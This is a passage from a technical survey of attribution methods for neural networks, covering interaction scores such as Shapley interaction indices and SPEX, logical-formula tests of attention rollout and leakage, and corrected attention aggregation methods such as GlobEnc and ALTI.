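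Aᵢf = Σ_j AᵢAⱼf

(Some work on rollout uses "first-order" in another sense, for terms with a single attention step.)

The polynomial x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals exclusive-or whenever both inputs are 0 or 1. Its second-order attributions at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), are as follows.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Input 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The constant function's table is all zeros, so it has the same sums. The nonzero table is also the difference between the identity matrix and the uniform matrix, the two attention matrices with equal column sums. In both cases, reducing pair scores to one score per input loses everything that distinguishes the two tables.

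Butler, Feng and Djurić tested the rule on 500 data points from a known eight-input function whose terms included 3x₁x₂x₃ and x₅x₆. They fitted a statistical model to the data and computed its attributions. The second-order scores showed which inputs acted together, and their sums approximately matched first-order scores computed directly. The third-order scores recovered the three-way products.

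The rule extends beyond Integrated Gradients. In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) prove that several kinds of interaction score add up to first-order scores in this way. For Shapley values, each input in a pair receives half of the pair's interaction, as in the exclusive-or calculation.

They also point out that applying an attribution method to its own output can count part of an interaction as an input's own effect. In the table above, each input's own effect, shown on the diagonal, is 0.5, although either input alone raises the output by 1. Their example is the function x₁ + x₁x₂² at (1, 1). Here x₂ has no effect unless x₁ is present, but applying Integrated Gradients twice gives x₂ an own effect of 4/9.

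Baniecki and colleagues avoid this by keeping input i present throughout. They treat its attribution as the payoff of a game among the other inputs and use Shapley values to measure how much each one changes that attribution. This gives the correct own effects, 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The scores also have a direction. With Integrated Gradients as the underlying method, x₂ adds 1/3 to x₁'s attribution, and x₁ adds 2/3 to x₂'s.

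### What the interaction indices measure

Without scoring every pair, the Shapley residuals of Kumar and colleagues show where first-order scores are unreliable. If an input adds the same amount to every possible group of other inputs, its Shapley value equals that amount and its residual is zero. In exclusive-or, an input adds 1 to an empty group and −1 to a group that contains the other input. These amounts differ, so the residual is not zero.

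Another of their examples compares x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1). If unknown inputs average to 0, all three Shapley values are 1 for both functions. In the second function, however, x₂ and x₃ have nonzero residuals, while the residual of x₁ is zero. The joint residual of {x₂, x₃} is also zero, so these two inputs interact only with each other.

A nonzero residual can come from correlations in the data rather than from an interaction inside the model. Some versions of Shapley values estimate unknown inputs from known ones, which can produce residuals when inputs are correlated, even if the model is purely additive.

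Integrated Hessians, the method of Janizek and colleagues, scores each pair by applying Integrated Gradients twice, as described above. It depends on second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in networks built from the function max(0, x). Janizek and colleagues therefore replace that function with a smooth approximation before computing the scores, without retraining the network.

DistilBERT classified the sentence "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler network without attention classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence, and its main interactions, such as "movie" with "bad", were negative. The pair scores suggest that the models disagreed because only DistilBERT had learned how the negation works.

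Other indices extend Shapley values. The Shapley interaction index averages the discrete derivative of a pair over all groups of other inputs. The Shapley–Taylor index keeps the separate effects of single inputs and divides all larger interactions among the pairs. Faith-Shap uses the scores whose sums best predict the model's output over all subsets of the inputs, weighting some subset sizes more than others. These definitions give the following scores for the three-way product at (1, 1, 1):

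| Index | Each input | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values alone | 1/3 | – | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

The output at this point is 1, so the Shapley interaction index does not divide it among inputs and pairs. The other two indices do, but in different ways. Tsai and colleagues explain that the properties that uniquely define the Shapley value for individual inputs allow more than one index for groups, so each definition adds a further requirement. Anyone who reports an interaction score therefore has to say which index they used.

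Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) designed SHAP-IQ to estimate such indices from a sample of subsets, because each definition had previously needed its own approximation technique. SHAP-IQ covers a broad class of indices and provides guarantees on the quality of the estimates, but users still have to choose which index to use.

### Matching words to parts of an image

First-order scores are especially limited for similarity models, whose output depends on how two inputs match. CLIP, for example, turns an image and a caption into two vectors and measures how similar they are. Suppose the image vector is the sum of the vectors for a dog patch and a cat patch, and the caption vector is the sum of the vectors for the words "dog" and "cat". Their dot product is then the sum of four terms, one for each pair of a word and a patch.

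If each word matches its own patch, the table of pair scores has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the model confuses the animals, the rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Every word and patch totals 1 in both cases, so the mistake doesn't show in a heat map of these totals. Unlike attention weights, these pair scores are interactions, since a pair contributes nothing if either member is missing.

Baniecki and colleagues tested this with grids of four labelled photographs and captions that named one to four of the objects. They measured the share of each explanation's total that fell on correct pairs of a word and a photograph. Random scores would get 0.25. The methods they tested included Chefer and colleagues' attention-based method. The table shows the results for CLIP.

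| Objects named | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-based, first-order | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Attention-based, second-order | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

With four objects, the first-order version was no better than chance because it could not show which word went with which photograph. It may still have highlighted relevant parts of the image, since every photograph was relevant to some word. The test assumes that CLIP itself matches words to the right objects, so it measures plausibility as well as faithfulness.

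Two methods designed for pairs, exCLIP and FIxLIP, scored 0.86 and 0.79 with four objects. Baniecki and colleagues could therefore build good pair scores from first-order attention scores, but only by recomputing the attention scores for many versions of the caption with different words masked.

### When one score per input is enough

Reduction is harmless if the output is additive, which means that it is a sum of functions of one input each:

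f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_n(x_n)

Butler, Feng and Djurić show that all second-order attributions between different inputs are then zero. The table has nonzero entries only on its diagonal, so summing its rows loses nothing. The attention matrix of such a model may still have large weights off the diagonal. Reducing that matrix to one score per input would lose information about which token attended to which, but you can state how much each input contributed without that information.

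An additive approximation may be good enough, even though real models are not exactly additive. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses such an approximation to find which parts of a prompt influenced a language model's answer. It treats the effect of removing several sentences as the sum of their scores, and cites earlier work in which such sums often predicted the effects of removal well. To score a sentence, the method adds up the attention it receives, weighting each head by a learned coefficient. One score per sentence suits someone who wants to know which sentence to check.

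Another argument for first-order scores is that they take less computation. A text of 128 tokens has 8,128 pairs and 341,376 groups of three. When Janizek and colleagues timed several methods on a small network with 500 inputs, they estimated that a rough sampling of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 examples. Their own method was much faster for large numbers of inputs, but the number of pairs still grows with the square of the number of inputs.

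Interactions are also harder to estimate accurately. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, derive bounds on the variance of the kind of estimate that SHAP-IQ uses. With n inputs and m sampled subsets, the bound grows with these quantities:

| Score | Growth of the variance bound |
|---|---|
| Single inputs | log n / m |
| Pairs | n / m |
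| Groups of three | n² / m |

With 100 inputs, and ignoring constants, scoring pairs takes about 22 times as many model runs as scoring single inputs for the same bound, and scoring groups of three takes about 2,200 times as many.

Thies and colleagues reduce the computation needed by fitting decision trees to the model's outputs on the sampled subsets and then computing the trees' interactions exactly. In tests on 54 datasets, this method, ProxySHAP, generally had lower errors than earlier ones. The trees do not match the model perfectly, so one can estimate the remaining difference by sampling and add a correction. But with many inputs, this estimate is often so noisy that it makes the interaction scores worse, so Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs.

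Even exact pair scores would be hard to read. Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order scores increase the "cognitive burden for the user". A table with thousands of entries explains little if the reader has to search it for the few that matter.

### Sparse interactions in language models

Interaction scores would be much more practical if only a few interactions mattered. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) builds on evidence that this is often true of language models. In its example sentence, "Her acting never fails to impress", first-order methods give "never" and "fails" positive scores, which is puzzling because both words sound negative on their own. SPEX instead identifies the pair as a double negative.

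SPEX runs the model many times with different words masked. It represents each word by 1 if present and −1 if masked. It then writes the output as a weighted sum of products of these numbers, with one product for each group of words. A three-way product, which pair scores cannot represent, is a single term in this sum. A text of n words has 2ⁿ terms, far too many to test individually. SPEX chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, so it can find the few large terms without listing the others.

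The interaction method SPEX works for inputs with up to about 1,000 parts, whereas earlier interaction methods could handle about 20. On long inputs, it predicted the model's output when parts of the input were randomly masked up to 20% better than first-order methods. For one question about a text of 128 sentences, the most important three-way interaction it found was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

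Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake. They gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. First-order scores attributed the error to both occurrences of the word "trolley". With SPEX, they found a four-way interaction between those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar form of the puzzle.

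With 100 inputs, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut this about tenfold by also using the fact that when a large group of words interacted strongly, the smaller groups inside it usually did too. Removing one member from a strongly interacting group left another strongly interacting group more than 80% of the time. Decision trees are good at finding such nested patterns. About 200 terms were enough to describe the model's behaviour on a single input.

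More recent evidence also suggests that interactions are sparse. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) measured them in several language models, using 20 inputs per combination of model and dataset. A few interactions were large, and the vast majority were close to zero.

SPEX needs interactions to be sparse, and ProxySPEX works less well when they are not nested. In a pure three-way product, for example, none of the smaller groups of inputs has any effect. Like removal tests, both methods also depend on how the model handles unfamiliar masked texts. Kang and colleagues concede that reading even a short list of interactions by hand can be slow.

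None of these calculations uses attention weights, but interactions also matter when people combine attention heads. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues treated the heads of Llama-3.1-8B as the inputs and the model's accuracy on history questions as the output. Interactions between heads accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers, especially interactions within the same layer. Using these interactions to choose which heads to remove kept the model more accurate than using a separate score for each head.

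For ordinary text, a compromise is to score phrases as well as single words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the move from scoring single tokens to scoring pairs and then spans of neighbouring words. A score for the phrase "not good" includes the joint effect of its two words and is as easy to read as a score for one word, but computing it requires knowing in advance which words belong together.

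## Testing leakage and score order on logical formulas

A logical formula gives a complete list of the inputs that decide its output, which nobody has for an ordinary text or photograph. Without that list, it is hard to count how often an attribution misses a deciding input. In *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (December 2024), Schwenke and Atzmueller trained small networks to compute logical formulas and checked the scores of 12 attribution methods, including rollout, against the formulas. Their follow-up, *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (January 2025), added raw attention, SHAP-IQ and more formulas.

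### The ANDOR formulas

Schwenke and Atzmueller call their formulas ANDOR. Most have two levels. At the lower level, each gate takes its own inputs and outputs true or false. An AND gate is true if all its inputs are true, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR (exclusive-or) gate if exactly one is. At the upper level, another AND, OR or XOR gate combines these results into the answer. Each formula also has inputs that belong to no gate and never affect the answer. Their scores serve as a reference point, because many methods give irrelevant inputs nonzero scores.

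One of the smaller formulas has an AND, an OR and an XOR gate with two inputs each, plus two irrelevant inputs. Schwenke and Atzmueller generate all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of the eight inputs, so no input is correlated with any other. The formula determines which inputs are enough to establish the answer. The table shows one sample for the version with AND at the upper level.

| Gate | Inputs | Result | Inputs needed |
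|---|---|---|---|
| AND | a₁ = 1, a₂ = 1 | true | a₁ and a₂ |
| OR | o₁ = 1, o₂ = 0 | true | o₁ |
| XOR | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | true | x₁ and x₂ |
| None | b₁ = 0, b₂ = 1 | – | none |

All three gates are true, so the answer is true, and establishing this requires five inputs. The OR gate is true whatever o₂ is. The XOR gate needs both its inputs, because it would be false if x₂ were also 1. If a₂ were 0, that input alone would be enough to establish that the answer is false.

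Only 24 of the 256 combinations make this formula true. Schwenke and Atzmueller therefore repeated examples of the rarer class in the training data until both classes were equally common. The 21 formulas in the follow-up also include single gates with four inputs, pairs of identical gates, gates with three inputs, and inputs with four possible values instead of two. The largest formulas have 65,536 combinations.

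### Masking and retraining

The test has four steps:

1. Train a network on a formula. The main results include only networks that answered every test example correctly, which about 75% did in the follow-up.
2. Compute a score for every input of every sample.
3. In each sample, find the highest score of any irrelevant input, and mask every input that does not score higher.
4. Train a new network on the masked samples and measure its accuracy.

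This test removes the least relevant inputs first. Removing the most relevant ones first would be harder to interpret, because the answer might still follow from a redundant input that remains.

Suppose a method gives the sample above these scores:

| a₁ | a₂ | x₁ | o₁ | b₁ | b₂ | x₂ | o₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The highest irrelevant score is 0.08, so the third step masks b₁, b₂, x₂ and o₂. Masking o₂ does no harm, but x₂ is needed.

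Needed information below baseline (NIB) is the percentage of samples in which at least one needed input scores below the highest-scoring irrelevant input. The sample counts as a failure because of x₂, although the method ranked the other four needed inputs correctly. This standard is strict. With two irrelevant inputs, a random ranking would fail on 20 out of 21 samples when five inputs are needed, and on two out of three when one is needed. NIB-Balanced averages the percentages for the two classes so that the more common class does not dominate.

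Logical accuracy is the accuracy reachable by applying logic to the inputs that remain visible. In the example, the XOR gate's output is undetermined without x₂, and so is the answer. Suppose the retrained network answers 90% of masked samples correctly, but the visible inputs determine the answer in only 60%. The logical accuracy difference is then 90 − 60 = 30 percentage points.

Some of this surplus may come from good guesses. An AND gate with two masked inputs, for example, is more likely to be false than true, so Schwenke and Atzmueller also computed a statistical version that allows for such guesses. In their first study, guessing could account for nearly all of the surplus when the upper gate was AND or OR, but a large surplus remained when it was XOR.

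### Class information in the choice of inputs

The remaining surplus can come from the mask itself. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a precise definition of this problem. Let v be the inputs that an attribution selects and a their values. The attribution is encoding if, for some selections that really occur,

P(label | inputs v have values a, and the attribution selected v) ≠ P(label | inputs v have values a)

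The choice of inputs contains information about the label that their values do not. Puli and colleagues imagine a method that selects a patient's height if pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour if it is not. Neither is a symptom, but anyone who knows this rule can diagnose pneumonia from the selection as accurately as from all the patient's data.

This also happens in practice. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) studied methods that train one network to select inputs and another to predict the label from the selection. Puli and colleagues recount that some of these methods selected a single black background pixel from images of handwritten digits, which was enough to predict the digit with over 90% accuracy. The pixel was always black, so only its position could indicate the digit.

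Encoding also occurs in methods that were not trained to select inputs. Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on only the masks from gradient-based attributions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full images. The masks of photographs may reveal the class by tracing an object's outline. ANDOR inputs have no outlines, so any class information in their masks must come from how the scores vary with the input values.

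Rong and colleagues reduce the problem by filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask hard to detect. This method cannot work for ANDOR, because the other inputs contain no information about a missing one.

ROAR, the test that removes the highest-scoring inputs and retrains, can miss encoding. Puli and colleagues prove this with three binary inputs, a, b and c. The label usually equals a if c is 1, and b if c is 0. An attribution that selects a when c is 1 and b when c is 0 reveals c through its choice, without ever selecting c. Once the selected input is removed, the other two contain no information about the label, so ROAR gives this attribution the best possible score. Schwenke and Atzmueller keep the highest-scoring inputs and compare the retrained network with the formula, which can expose the extra information.

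They also devised two measures of where this information is. DCA stands for "double class assignment", meaning that the same visible inputs lead the retrained network to two different classes. Full-DCA looks for class information in the irrelevant inputs. Take the formula "a₁ AND a₂" with one irrelevant input, b:

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂, b | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Answer | true | false |
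| After masking | 1, ?, ? | 1, ?, 1 |

The two samples have identical visible relevant inputs and differ only in b. If the retrained network answers both correctly, it must be using whether b is masked, even though b is irrelevant to the answer. Full-DCA is the percentage of such cases among the samples on which the original and the retrained network agree. The usual threshold would mask every irrelevant input, so Full-DCA uses thresholds of 100%, 80% and 50% of each sample's average score.

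Minimal-DCA applies the same idea to one gate at a time, in samples where that gate clearly matters. In the eight-input sample, changing a₂ from 1 to 0 changes the answer from true to false. If the masks hide a₂ in both versions, the AND gate shows (1, ?) in both. But if they hide o₁ in only one version, a retrained network can distinguish the two using the OR gate, even though that gate's real inputs are the same in both.

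### Rollout and raw attention

The follow-up compares 14 methods on the 21 formulas, using two-layer transformers and small convolutional networks (CNNs). Schwenke and Atzmueller trained 404,880 networks for it, including retrained networks. They combine raw attention by taking the sum or the maximum over heads and layers, without multiplying matrices. They call their version of rollout LRP-Rollout, after the software it comes from, and describe it as a way of aggregating attention matrices. They use the row maximum to get one score per input from either method.

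The table shows averages, in percentage points for the accuracy differences and in percent for everything else. Lower is better throughout. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of input subsets.

| Measure | Rollout | Raw attention | Integrated Gradients | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIB-Balanced | 34.80 | 48.07 | 26.37 | 45.16 |
| NIB, all samples | 28.91 | 35.05 | 24.55 | 40.44 |
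| Logical accuracy difference | 27.02 | 28.78 | 22.34 | 38.72 |
| The same, allowing for guesses | 12.55 | 13.02 | 13.95 | 16.72 |
| Full-DCA | 14.92 | 11.51 | 11.19 | 6.40 |
| Minimal-DCA | 36.18 | 20.76 | 22.06 | 31.35 |

Rollout ranks the needed inputs better than raw attention. On NIB-Balanced, rollout places fifth of 14 methods and raw attention places eleventh. Rollout's lead is 13 points when both classes count equally but only 6 when all samples count equally, so much of it comes from the rarer class. Integrated Gradients has the best (lowest) NIB-Balanced score but still misses a needed input in about a quarter of samples.

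Rollout also leaks more than raw attention on both DCA measures. It ranks eighth on each, while raw attention ranks fifth on Full-DCA and second on Minimal-DCA. The 3.4-point gap on Full-DCA is too small to mean much, because the results varied widely between networks. The 15.4-point gap on Minimal-DCA is more substantial and suggests that rollout-based masks more often place information about one gate in the inputs of another.

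Masks based on raw attention do not necessarily contain less class information overall than rollout's. The two methods have almost the same logical accuracy difference, with rollout's slightly lower. Schwenke and Atzmueller note that raw attention had a DCA of zero for many formula types even though its retrained networks did better than the visible inputs allowed. The information must therefore have been somewhere the two DCA measures do not cover.

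The study did not measure multi-hop leakage, so the DCA results are also not evidence of it. Schwenke and Atzmueller attribute rollout's extra leakage to "suboptimal aggregation", but they did not test which step causes it. The corrected form of rollout from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* did no better. Its NIB-Balanced score was 35.92, and its Minimal-DCA of 48.20 was the highest of all 14 methods.

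Integrated Gradients and rollout tie for first place overall, and raw attention is third. This ranking averages each method's ranks on four groups of measures, including one based on the classification test described below. When Schwenke and Atzmueller averaged over types of formula instead, raw attention rose to second and rollout fell to third. Raw attention did best on the formulas with all three kinds of lower gate, and rollout on those with only OR gates. The comparison with other methods is also uneven, because Schwenke and Atzmueller ran the two attention methods only on transformers but ran Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP on CNNs as well.

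### Using the scores to classify

Masks always risk adding information, so Schwenke and Atzmueller also tested the scores without them. They used the Global Coherence Representation (GCR), which turns the scores into a simple classifier. They had developed it for time series in *Extracting Interpretable Local and Global Representations from Attention on Time Series* (2023). If a score measures how strongly an input supports a class, adding up the scores should reproduce the network's answers.

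The first-order form is called the Global Trend Matrix (GTM). For each class c, it records the average score G_c(i, v) that the value v receives at position i in samples of that class. To classify a new sample, it looks up the score of each input value, adds up these scores and divides by the highest possible sum for the class:

S_c(x) = Σ_i G_c(i, x_i) / Σ_i max_v G_c(i, v)

The GTM assigns each sample to the class with the highest result, here "true" or "false". Suppose the averages for the class "true" at two positions are 0.6 and 0.5 for the value 1, and 0.2 and 0.1 for the value 0. For the sample (1, 0), the result for "true" is then (0.6 + 0.1) / (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 0.64.

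The second-order form, the Full Coherence Attention Matrix (FCAM), does the same with pairs, recording the average score between value u at position i and value v at position j. With eight inputs, it looks up 64 scores per class, compared with eight for the first-order form. For methods without pair scores, it uses a matrix of copied first-order scores.

The table shows how often each classifier's output matched the network's. All the networks included were fully accurate, so this is also each classifier's accuracy. GradCAM is a heat-map method designed for CNNs.

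| Method | Source of pair scores | GTM | FCAM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | the method itself | 60.02 | 76.48 | 16.46 |
| Rollout | the method itself | 68.37 | 70.48 | 2.11 |
| SHAP-IQ | the method itself | 52.89 | 60.53 | 7.64 |
| KernelSHAP | copied | 51.09 | 67.00 | 15.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | copied | 50.07 | 63.36 | 13.29 |
| GradCAM | copied | 66.96 | 74.62 | 7.66 |

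Raw attention had the best FCAM result of all 14 methods, although it ranked needed inputs poorly. Schwenke and Atzmueller suggest that the pair scores contained useful information and that reducing them to one score per input may have lost it.

The KernelSHAP result weakens this argument, because KernelSHAP gained almost as much as raw attention even though its pair scores are only copies. The ten methods with copied pair scores gained 8.3 points on average, and the four with pair scores of their own gained 6.6. An improvement from GTM to FCAM is therefore not evidence that a method's pair scores are informative.

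Much of the gain may come from the FCAM's use of pairs of input values. For exclusive-or with two inputs, if every input gets a score of 1 in every sample, the GTM is identical for both classes and cannot distinguish them. The FCAM can, because the pair "first input 1, second input 0" occurs only when the answer is true, so its cell contains 1 in the FCAM for "true" and is empty in the one for "false". If empty cells count as zero, the FCAM classifies all four combinations correctly, even though the scores contain no information.

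In larger formulas, most pairs of values occur in both classes, so this effect is weaker. Running the FCAM with constant or shuffled scores would show how much of its accuracy comes from the pairs alone, but Schwenke and Atzmueller do not report this control.

Always giving each formula's more common answer would be right about 77% of the time, averaged equally over all 21 formulas, which is about the same as raw attention's 76.48%. In the eight-input formula above, always answering "false" is right for 232 of the 256 combinations, or 91%. The GCR does not use class frequencies in this way, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it shows that high agreement with the network doesn't require informative scores.

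### How the reduction affects the comparison

The reduction may matter because the row maximum can give a low score to an input that many tokens attend to, if that input spreads its own attention evenly. Raw attention's high NIB may therefore partly result from using the row maximum rather than from the attention weights themselves.

For rollout, the row maximum will often be the token's score on itself, which is the share of its content that stays in place. In ordinary two-layer rollout, the identity matrix makes this score at least 0.25. With eight inputs, that leaves at most 0.75 for the other seven, or 0.11 each on average. A user who displays the [CLS] row sees quite different numbers, so the comparison of rollout with raw attention may not carry over to such heat maps.

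The corrected rollout method suggests how large the effect could be. Schwenke and Atzmueller tested it with the row maximum and with an added [CLS] token that provides one score per input. NIB-Balanced rose from 35.92 with the row maximum to 53.00 with [CLS], while Minimal-DCA fell from 48.20 to 29.71. These differences are larger than those between rollout and raw attention. The reduction may not be the only cause, because the [CLS] version also gives the network an extra input.

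### Limits of the logical test

The formula gives the correct answer but doesn't describe how the network calculates it. The network's output is a real number that may change slightly when an irrelevant input changes, even if the predicted class stays the same. A nonzero score for that input could then be faithful to the network. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge this limitation, though they still expect relevant inputs to score highest. Their results are therefore a good count of how often scores disagree with the formula, but only an approximate measure of faithfulness.

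The experiments also do not isolate the cause of the leakage. Full-DCA was most consistently above zero for formulas with AND, OR and XOR gates at the lower level. These formulas also have the most combinations, so the number of samples may matter as much as the logic. Schwenke and Atzmueller consider other explanations, including the networks' internal workings and the loss of interactions in first-order scores, which cannot represent exclusive-or. They interpret the large variation between networks as a sign that leakage depends on the individual model.

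Two-layer transformers are also a mild test of rollout, since its rows become nearly identical only in much deeper models. The treatment of negative scores gave some of rollout's competitors a small advantage. For each method, Schwenke and Atzmueller tried keeping negative scores, setting them to zero or dropping the minus sign, and chose whichever gave the lowest NIB. This choice could not help rollout, because it is computed from attention weights, which are never negative.

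It is unclear how often the same problems occur in real data. Schwenke and Atzmueller argue that a method that fails on simple relations cannot be fully trusted on complex ones. *Evaluating Interpretability using Logical Relations* (2025), their follow-up conference paper on the same kind of test, says that encoding leads to "unreliable interpretations". But it also suggests that images and text mostly involve AND and OR relations and rarely XOR, which could explain why many methods work reasonably well there. Neither view is based on a test with real data.

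### Feature leakage in the original model

Credit can also reach irrelevant inputs without any masking or retraining. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, found this with gradients. Each image in their BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

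The trained networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the square pattern almost never changed their predictions. Yet the gradients highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues suspected this was because the digit could appear in either block. To check, they trained new networks on images with the digit always at the top, and the gradients then highlighted only the digit. They call the effect feature leakage, meaning the gradients for one image also highlight places where the informative feature appears in other images.

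They also proved that this can happen in a simplified version of the task. The input has d blocks. One of the first d/2 contains the signal, and all the other blocks contain only noise. For an idealised, infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is an optimal classifier whose gradient is equally large on all d/2 possible signal positions and zero on the rest. With ten blocks, the gradient gives five of them equal scores, although only one contains the signal.

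Such a gradient is a reasonable measure of sensitivity, since a digit-like mark in the other block might well change the output. But a user would be misled by reading it as showing which part of this image decided the prediction.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to make it fail, largely removed the effect, and the gradients of these networks highlighted the digit, not the square pattern. Shah and colleagues found a similar contrast on ordinary photographs using DiffROAR, a version of ROAR. DiffROAR trains one network on the highest-scoring pixels and another on the lowest-scoring ones, then compares their accuracy. For standard networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the largest gradients were less informative than those with the smallest when each network saw less than 40% of the pixels. For adversarially trained networks,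 the pixels with the largest gradients were more informative. The BlockMNIST evidence is stronger because DiffROAR depends on retraining, and the pattern of removed pixels may itself contain class information.

Schwenke and Atzmueller regard feature leakage as similar to what they observed, and mention weak robustness as a possible cause of both. But they did not test adversarial training on ANDOR, and Shah and colleagues did not test transformers. Feature leakage cannot easily explain Full-DCA either. In BlockMNIST, the square pattern appears where other images have a digit, whereas an irrelevant ANDOR input does not matter in any sample. Such an input is more like the noise blocks in the proof, where the gradient is zero.

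Minimal-DCA is a closer match because it detects information in inputs that do not distinguish the two samples being compared but do matter in others. It was higher than Full-DCA for all 14 methods. This is consistent with feature leakage, but the two measures use different thresholds and count different cases.

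## Corrected versions of attention aggregation

Rollout uses only attention weights and a fixed share for the residual connection. It leaves out what tokens pass to each other, which output the user wants to explain, and most of the network's other computation. Corrected methods include some of these factors, and one fits attention directly to measured effects.

### Vector lengths

Norm-weighted attention, which Kobayashi and colleagues proposed in 2020, replaces an attention weight with the length of the vector that one token passes to another. For a layer with several heads, the score is

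N_ij = ‖ Σ_h α_ij^h f^h(x_j) ‖

where x_j is token j's vector and f^h applies head h's value and output matrices to it. The order of the steps matters. If one head passes (3, 0) from token j to token i and another passes (−2, 0), the sum is (1, 0) and the score is 1. Averaging the attention weights would count both heads in full, although they mostly cancel.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested the method on BERT and on a German-to-English translation model, where one can check which German word each English word translates. Matching each English word to the German word with the longest vector gave more accurate pairs than matching by attention weight. When the model had just read "a" and was about to produce "student", its earlier layers focused on "ein" and its later ones on "Schüler".

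Norm-weighted attention still describes only a single attention step and leaves out the residual connection. *Beyond Intuition* also uses vector length to correct for vectors that shrink.

### The residual connection and normalisation

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the method to the whole attention block. They add token i's own incoming vector to its contribution to itself. They then pass each contribution z through layer normalisation, the step that rescales a vector after each addition:

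g(z) = γ ⊙ (z − mean(z)) / s

Here γ is a list of learned numbers and s is the standard deviation of the complete vector, not of z alone. Because every contribution is divided by the same s, the contributions still add up to the block's output, apart from a learned constant.

The mixing ratio measures how much a token takes from others. It is the length of the combined contribution from other tokens, divided by the sum of that length and the length of the token's own contribution. If the lengths are 1 and 4, the ratio is 0.2. Ordinary rollout assumes a ratio of roughly 0.5, but the measured ratios were much lower, so attention between tokens changes the vectors less than people had assumed.

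*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) adds the second residual connection and the second normalisation, which follow the feed-forward part. It leaves out the feed-forward part's own output, which is nonlinear and so cannot be split into a separate piece for each token. It then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers as rollout does, but without the 0.5I term, because the matrices already include the residual connection.

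They measured the rank correlation between the [CLS] row and gradient × input scores in BERT on three tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and detecting hate speech (HateXplain). All the methods in the table multiply the layers' matrices.

| What each layer's matrix contains | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
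| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, residual fixed at half (ordinary rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Vector lengths, measured residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

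Most of the improvement comes from vector lengths and the measured residual connection. Adding only the first normalisation makes the scores much worse, so including more of the layer does not necessarily help. The comparison also measures agreement with a gradient-based attribution method, so it does not test whether the scores predict the effect of removing a word.

### Distance instead of length

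Ferrando and colleagues used the same breakdown of the attention block in their method, ALTI, but objected to measuring contributions by length. Length ignores direction, and a few coordinates with very large values can dominate it because it squares every coordinate. ALTI instead measures how close token j's contribution, T_ij, is to the block's output, y_i, by adding up absolute differences:

c_ij = max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − ‖y_i − T_ij‖₁)

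It divides these scores by their sum, so each row adds up to 1, and then multiplies the layers' matrices together. Suppose the output is (4, 2) and one token contributes (3, 0). The output's size is 4 + 2 = 6 and the distance between the two vectors is 1 + 2 = 3, so the token's score before division is 6 − 3 = 3.

In removal tests on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, ALTI had the best comprehensiveness for every model and dataset. For BERT on the IMDb film reviews, it scored 0.308, against 0.207 for GlobEnc, 0.090 for rollout and 0.214 for the best gradient method. On average, its comprehensiveness was 58% better than Integrated Gradients'. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation with gradients, because removal tests measure how the output responds to changes in the input.

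### Why positive scores cannot show cancellation

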